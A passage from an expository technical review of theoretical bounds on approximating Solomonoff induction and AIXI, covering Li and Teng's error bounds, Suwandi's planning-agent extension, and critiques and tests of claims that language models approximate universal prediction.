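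Training could easily miss such a prefix. A string with a probability of 2^(−30) appears about once in a billion samples, and each of Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks trained on 64 million samples. The training data would therefore probably not show what follows the prefix. But the theorem only establishes that some predictor within the budget fails there. A trained network that has learned to continue runs of zeros would probably do so after an unfamiliar prefix too. Li and Teng suggest that their results help explain why models can score well on broad benchmarks and badly on rare tasks. The theorems allow for such a gap, but finding its cause in a particular network requires testing that network.

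The total error over *n* symbols also cannot exceed 2*n*, so an error of 10.7 million requires more than five million symbols. For a sequence of 256 symbols, the maximum is 512. With η = 0.01, the penalty term exceeds 512 once the description reaches 16 bits, and from that length on the bound allows a predictor to be wrong on every symbol.

### Changing the mix of training data

If a task is rare in training but important in use, engineers can give it more weight. Li and Teng prove a bound for the case where the test weights are at most *C* times the training weights in every environment. Compared with the ideal mixture for the test weights, the average excess error is at most

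$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2$$

For a family of tasks that makes up 1% of the training data, *C* is 100, and with η = 0.01 the bound is about 8.9. If the family makes up half of the data, *C* is 2 and the bound is about 0.9. The smaller bound is a reason to collect or generate more examples of important tasks, provided that training on the new mix reaches the same accuracy.

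The same theorem covers a change of universal machine. If translating programs between two machines takes up to *c* bits, the approximation penalty can grow by a factor of 4^*c*, which is about a million for *c* = 10. The choice of machine therefore matters more for an approximate predictor than for the exact prior.

Li and Teng consider other training objectives. One controls the loss separately for each category of task, so that good results in common categories can't compensate for bad ones in rare categories. Another averages the square of each sequence's total log loss, which gives sequences with very high losses more influence. The penalty term then grows with the square root of η/*w*_μ, although η measures a different loss.

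A learner trained on finite data may give zero probability to an outcome it has never seen, which makes the expected KL divergence infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring the distance from the mixture in squared error. They prove that the part of the expected error due to finite data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows, but the rate in the proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every 256-bit string is possible, the bound starts to shrink only after more than 10^153 training sequences. Networks can learn useful patterns from far less data, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much they need.

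### Agents that choose what happens next

In October 2026, Suwandi extended Li and Teng's results to agents that plan with a learned model and so influence which of the model's predictions matter.

In this setting, the model learns from interactions in which a training policy chose the actions, and η is the extra log loss on those interactions. A new policy then uses the model. Suwandi measures coverage with a number κ, the largest factor by which the new policy makes any combination of history and action more likely than the training policy did. For example, if the training policy took an action 1% of the time and the agent always takes it, κ can be 100. The error in environment μ is then at most of the order of

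$$K(\mu)+\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

With η = 0.01, a 30-bit environment and κ = 100, the penalty scale rises from about 10 million to about a billion. Suwandi proves that infinitely many environments also reach this order. In the proof, the bad forecasts come after two unlikely events, the rare prefix and the rare action. Training interactions reach these forecasts a hundred times less often than before, so the same budget allows a hundred times as many of them.

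The rarity of an environment matters only to the extent that earlier observations have revealed which environment the agent is in, so the two kinds of rarity do not always multiply. If all environments produce the same percepts until the last cycle, the model cannot make errors before then that affect only one of them, and the penalty is at most on the order of κη. If the observations identify the environment early, the full product can apply.

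Prediction errors do not always lead to bad decisions, so Suwandi also bounds the loss of reward. With reward on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that plans perfectly with the learned model loses at most √(2 ln 2 · κη) compared with the best policy under the exact mixture, if the training data covers both policies to within a factor of κ. With η = 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.12 when κ is 1. When κ is 100, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

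In one of Suwandi's examples, planning makes an agent choose the one action sequence its learned model gets wrong. The agent chooses between two actions 20 times and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. The probability of a reward of 1 is one quarter if the agent chooses action 0 every time, and one half for every other sequence. The model is right about the other sequences but predicts three quarters for this one. An agent acting randomly during training tries this sequence about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the log loss. The planner chooses it every time, and its expected reward is one quarter instead of one half.

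Suwandi applies the results to Golden Handcuffs, a design by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen for an agent that hands control to a mentor when its expected reward is too low. An agent with an approximate model may fail to hand over control when the ideal agent would. Raising the threshold by a suitable safety margin prevents this, but the two agents can still act differently when neither hands over control. For instance, if two actions are tied under the ideal mixture, an arbitrarily small error can make the approximate agent choose differently from the ideal one. The approximate agent then always fails in an environment where only the ideal agent's choice works.

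### What computability changes

The bad predictor in the rare-prefix construction copies its other forecasts from the exact mixture, so it need not be computable. To show that computable predictors can incur the same penalty, Suwandi rounds the bad predictor's forecasts to fractions and stores them in a finite table. If the rounding is fine enough, the table stays within the budget η and still has an excess error of the same order. Each environment and length needs its own table, and the proof sets no limit on the table's size, so limits on memory or running time might reduce the penalty. Suwandi leaves open whether they do.

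The error bounds depend on how much weight the training distribution gives an environment, how much excess loss remains after training, and how well the training data covers the agent's actions. The arithmetical hierarchy doesn't measure any of these quantities. Retraining a network on a different mix of data can change all three, even though the network is still computable and the Solomonoff prior is still uncomputable.

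Because the universal mixture is uncomputable, a trained network, like any single computable predictor, cannot stay within a fixed η of it on sequences of every length. Suwandi proves this with a version of Putnam's construction. If the sequence it produces has weight *w* in the mixture, the KL divergence over *H* symbols is at least 0.68*wH* − 1, so the divergence eventually exceeds any limit. However, the program that generates the sequence must contain a description of the network, which makes *w* extremely small. Even if the program took only 1,000 bits and *w* were 2^(−1,000), the sequence would need more than 10^301 symbols before this lower bound rose above zero.

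## Claims that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Some researchers argue that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction too, even though developers train them on text, images and code, not on the output of random programs. Wan and Mei (2025) make the most explicit case in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They note that the Solomonoff prior is "semi-computable" (lower semicomputable) and take this to mean that "we can approximate it increasingly well using computable functions". They conclude that training a language model approximates the prior, and that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) approximates the induction.

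The remark about semicomputability is true of a procedure that runs every program and adds up the weights of those that print the data. Training a network is a different procedure, and we can't infer its result from the existence of the first. The conclusion therefore depends on a construction that connects language models to programs.

### Turning a language model into a program

Wan and Mei start with a trained model and a text *x*, and build a program that prints *x*. The program contains the model, a compressed copy of *x*, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed. They compress *x* with arithmetic coding, which uses about log₂(1/*p*) bits for a token to which the model assigned probability *p*. For example, a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1. When the program runs, it first restores *x* and then uses the model and the seed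 to generate a continuation.

The weights stay fixed after training, so Wan and Mei build them into the universal machine. Each program then consists of the number of decoding steps *n*(*x*), the seed *s* and the compressed text *e*(*x*). They add up the weights of these programs for every possible seed:

$$\overline{M}(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}2^{-\ell(n(x),\,s,\,e(x))}\;\le\;M(x)$$

Here ℓ is the total length of the three parts. Every program in this sum also belongs to the sum that defines *M*, so *M̄*(*x*) cannot exceed *M*(*x*). Training lowers the model's log loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises *M̄*(*x*). Wan and Mei conclude that *M̄* approaches *M* as the loss falls.

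Every seed in the sum is paired with the same compressed copy of *x* and affects only what comes after it. So unlike the programs in Solomonoff's sum, the seeds don't represent different explanations of the text. In Wan and Mei's calculation, including all of them multiplies the total by only π²/6, or about 1.6.

To get predictions, they compare *M̄* for a text of *t* tokens with *M̄* for the same text plus one more token, and find that

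$$\frac{\overline{M}(xy)}{\overline{M}(x)}\;\approx\;\frac14\left(\frac{t}{t+1}\right)^{2}P(y\mid x)$$

where *x* is the text so far, *y* is the next token and *P* is the language model's own probability. The factor in front of *P* is the same for every possible next token, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to add up to one. What remains is *P*, the prediction that the model was already making.

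### Why a rising lower bound is not enough

*M̄* could rise with every improvement in the model and still level off far below *M*. A program of perhaps 1,000 bits can calculate the first million binary digits of π, so *M* gives them a probability of at least about 2^(−1,000). A language model that cannot calculate them and rates 0 and 1 as equally likely for each digit needs a million bits to encode them, so *M̄* is about 2^(−1,000,000). Lower loss on ordinary text doesn't change this unless the network itself learns to calculate the digits, because the short program for π is missing from the sum.

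Even on text that the model predicts well, *M̄* shrinks faster than *M*. If the average loss is 2 bits per token, the model gives a 1,000-token text a probability of about 2^(−2,000). Wan and Mei's program also has to encode the number of decoding steps and the length of the compressed text, which takes about 42 more bits, or about 82 for a million tokens. (Their formula allows a further two bits per token, which explains the 4 in the denominator, but a good arithmetic coder needs only about two for the whole text.) *M̄* is therefore smaller than the model's probability by a factor that grows with the length of the text. By dominance, *M* never drops below a fixed fraction of the model's probability. So for any given model, the ratio of *M̄* to *M* tends to zero as the text gets longer, and the rescaling step hides this.

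On a machine without the weights built in, the program would have to include them, and seven billion 16-bit weights take up 112 billion bits. A program that stores a 1,000-token text letter by letter needs only around 32,000 bits, so the language model would contribute almost nothing to *M* for that text. Building the weights into the machine avoids this, but *M* depends on the machine, so each training step defines a new *M*. A falling loss therefore does not show that *M̄* is getting closer to any fixed target.

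The construction also works for every computable predictor, including an untrained network with random weights. Arithmetic coding with that network compresses badly, but the sum is still at most *M*, and rescaling still returns the network's own predictions. Sterkenburg discusses specially designed universal machines that rely on the same freedom to make any predictor count as an approximation. Wan and Mei could reply that a trained network has a higher *M̄*, which is true, but only because it compresses the text better, as we already knew from its log loss.

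Wan and Mei use their result to explain several features of language models, including their ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error of the exact prior, and they apply it as if it also covered the language model. From this they suggest that a model learns fastest from examples it predicts badly. They tested the idea on three text classification tasks with two Qwen and two Llama models, using ten examples in each case. In all 12 comparisons, examples on which the model had low confidence led to higher accuracy than high-confidence ones, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. The technique may be useful, but the result is weak evidence for the theory, because many accounts of learning would predict that a model gains little from examples it already gets right.

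### More cautious versions of the claim

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, report that Mei and Wan have since described the construction as a "computable surrogate" and explicitly assumed that *M̄*(*x*) is already close to *M*(*x*) for the text so far. This version is more accurate, but it assumes most of what the earlier argument needed to prove. In the 2025 construction, *M̄*(*x*) also cannot stay within a fixed factor of *M*(*x*) for texts of every length.

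Zenil and colleagues accept that a language model can be part of such a construction, but they deny that the training objective is enough on its own. Minimizing log loss pushes a model towards the distribution of its training data, and nothing in the loss gives shorter programs more weight. If the training data comes from random programs, the data supplies that weighting. A model trained on internet text would have to get it from the text, the developers' selection of that text, the network's architecture or something the network learns internally. Zenil and colleagues do not rule out the last possibility.

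Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, present the idea as a set of hypotheses to investigate. In its favour, they point out that some neural networks with unlimited numerical precision can emulate any Turing machine. They also cite evidence that a randomly initialized network contains small parts that could be trained alone to perform about as well as the whole network. In their view, a random network may contain something close to every program, and training may give more weight to the relevant ones, much as Solomonoff induction does.

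Young and Witbrock give equal space to the evidence against the idea that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction. In earlier experiments, transformers generalized well on tasks that need only a small, fixed memory, and did worse on tasks that need more. Real networks also have limited precision, which restricts the memory they can use to emulate a program. Transformers trained on random programs predicted badly beyond the length of their training sequences, though Young and Witbrock suggest this may simply be because the networks had never seen the codes that mark later positions. They therefore add weaker hypotheses, that a transformer might resemble Solomonoff induction with limited memory, or a mixture of finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states.

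These weaker hypotheses are more plausible and easier to test. The argument from emulation is the least convincing part because it concerns what some choice of weights could do, not which weights training finds or whether they favour short programs. Young now also thinks that both this paper and Wan and Mei's miss a significant part of how language models work, because Solomonoff induction has no counterpart to training.

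*Proof idea*, a proof sketch posted on an online forum, makes a narrower claim. It treats a transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output as a universal machine with limits on program length, time and memory. Bayesian learning over the transformer's weights would then be a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. The claim at least specifies which programs are in the mixture. But developers train models by adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the loss, not by averaging over all possible weights, so applying the claim to real models would require showing that the two procedures give similar predictions.

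### A test on 26 language models

Zenil and colleagues also tested existing models. Nobody can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so they replaced it with a class of programs small enough to list completely. Each program prints an endless sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

| Kind of program | Number of programs | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one digit | 3 | 3.58 |
| Repeats a block of two to five digits | 360 | 6.17 to 12.25 |
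| Chooses each digit from the previous one | 81 | 9.34 |
| Chooses each digit from the previous two | 177,147 | 20.43 |
| Total | 177,591 | |

As in Solomonoff's prior, a program's weight halves with each additional bit of length. A program that repeats one digit therefore has about 117,000 times the weight of a program from the largest group.

The main test compares each language model with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, the counting rule that MC-AIXI-CTW uses inside its trees. The KT code predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far, ignoring the order. If a mixture includes the KT code with a weight of 0.10, its total log loss exceeds the KT code's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Zenil and colleagues built such a mixture from their class of programs, and its loss exceeded the KT code's by at most 3.316 bits.

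They then ran 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion weights. Each model read a sequence of digits, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to 0, 1 and 2 as the next digit, rescaled to add up to one. On its worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the KT code, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst model 128 bits. No model stayed within the 3.32-bit allowance.

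Some of these shortfalls are large. On its worst sequence, the median model was 36.5 bits behind the KT code, which itself loses at least 5.6 bits on any sequence of 24 digits, so the model lost at least 42 bits. A predictor that ignored the data and always gave each digit a probability of one third would have lost 38. The median model must therefore have made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong.

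The 3.32-bit allowance comes from giving the KT code a weight of 0.10, not from Solomonoff induction itself. If the shortest program for the KT code on some universal machine were 100 bits long, the corresponding guarantee for exact Solomonoff induction would allow a shortfall of about 100 bits, and at least half of the 26 models would be well within it. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a similar guarantee with a larger constant.

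They therefore extended the test to 256 digits for some of the models, to see whether the shortfall stops growing. For the three models closest to the allowance, it settled at about 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the KT code a smaller weight. For three others it kept growing. Continued growth is better evidence against such a guarantee than a large shortfall after 24 digits, although the shortfall could still level off after 256 digits.

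The test measures a preference for short programs, but a model's result also depends heavily on how well it hedges against sequences that no simple program prints. There are about 280 billion possible sequences of 24 digits, and the 177,591 programs can print only a tiny fraction of them. A mixture of these programs alone would give every other sequence a probability of zero and fail the test completely. The reference mixture passes because Zenil and colleagues added the KT code to it.

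Another test checked whether a model's predictions could come from any mixture of the listed programs, whatever their weights. In 80 of 91 runs they could not, and in the other 11 the probabilities varied too much between repeated readings to tell. But any predictor that gives weight to possibilities outside the list would fail this test, including Solomonoff induction itself.

The researchers also looked at whether larger models distribute their losses more like the mixture weighted by program length. Larger Qwen3.5 models appeared to, but larger Gemma 4 models appeared to match it less closely. Much of the Qwen trend disappeared when the researchers put a space after each digit, so they conclude that the data don't establish an effect of size in either direction.

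This sensitivity to spacing is a reason to be cautious about the other numbers too. The models were measured reading bare digits, and the probability they gave to anything other than the three digits was discarded. For one model, that was up to 83% of the total. Zenil and colleagues limit their claims to this setting and write that the tests do not show that neural systems are incapable of algorithmic induction. The tests also do not cover a language model that writes and runs programs as part of a larger system.

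Other evidence is more favourable to language models. GPT-2 models, which OpenAI trained only on web text, predicted the output of short random programs much better than statistical models that use only the last few bits. They did nearly as well as a network trained briefly on such programs, although larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones. These results are consistent with approximate Solomonoff induction, but also with many other methods. Zenil and colleagues propose a more informative experiment, using sequences that are equally regular by statistical measures but come from programs of different complexity.

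Zenil also has a stake in the question, having helped develop rival methods for estimating algorithmic probability. The Coding Theorem Method runs large numbers of small programs and counts how often each output appears, and the Block Decomposition Method extends the estimates to longer strings by splitting the strings up. The paper recommends both as a better route towards Solomonoff induction. In one of its experiments, several methods predicted the next 64 bits of a sequence from the first 16. A prior based on the Block Decomposition Method was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a small transformer trained only on the 16 bits. Unlike the transformer, the first method could choose from a list of candidate programs. Giving every compatible candidate the same weight worked better still, at 74.8%, so having the list mattered more than favouring simple programs.

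### AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues apply the theory to the future of AI. They describe a scale based on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Superintelligence comes after human-level AI on this scale, and they define it as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. AIXI is the endpoint, and increasingly powerful systems can only approximate it from below.

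AIXI ranks highest only when performance is averaged over all these tasks. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialized method, such as a large transformer, may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network's architecture and training method together. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one should first give AIXI the same training data. Even if AIXI is a well-defined upper limit, that does not show that a particular way of building AI leads towards it.

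Most of their statements about practice are careful. They write that some algorithms are guaranteed to approximate AIXI better with more computation but remain impractical, and that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. By their figures, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, or about a millionfold in total. That growth would let an exhaustive search like AIXItl's handle programs only about 20 bits longer, which helps explain why brute force is impractical.

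Genewein and colleagues suggest that the theory may still support scaling up present methods. Research on Self-AIXI and AIQI indicates that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. Research on training with random programs indicates that minimizing log loss could in principle produce a universal predictor. Together, these results might justify training a huge model on data from a very broad range of tasks and then adding planning. Genewein and colleagues write that the arguments "lend some support" to the conjecture that pretraining and fine-tuning can achieve quite a lot, but that they are "neither complete nor conclusive".

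They state two of the premises themselves, that the network is expressive enough to represent the right predictions and that the training algorithm is powerful enough to find them. The convergence proof for random programs relies on the same two assumptions and gives no rate of convergence. So even if both held, a developer could not use the proof to predict whether ten times as much computation would produce a large improvement or a negligible one.

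The suggestion also depends on replacing random programs with internet text. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, the review that Genewein and colleagues cite for this step, derives the ideal predictor from the mixture of sources that generates the training data. For internet text, that mixture reflects what people have written and what developers have selected. It may be more useful than the Solomonoff prior for tasks people care about, but a predictor based on it isn't guaranteed to learn every computable pattern. Genewein and colleagues recommend collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources, which is sensible whether or not the result approximates a universal prior.

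A further premise is that good predictions lead to good decisions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how closely current agent software matches AIXI's planning, or how far reinforcement learning teaches a model to plan implicitly. The bounds on approximate prediction give a reason to doubt that good predictions are enough for good decisions, since a planner can seek out the rare situations in which its model is wrong.

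AIXI's definition doesn't establish these premises, which concern networks, training data and planning. The theory offers an argument that present methods could reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers", but progress could still stall for practical reasons. Better evidence for scaling comes from measurements of trained networks, whose performance has often improved along approximate power laws as developers increased model size, data and computation. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether these trends will continue far enough to produce superintelligence, and they list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models.
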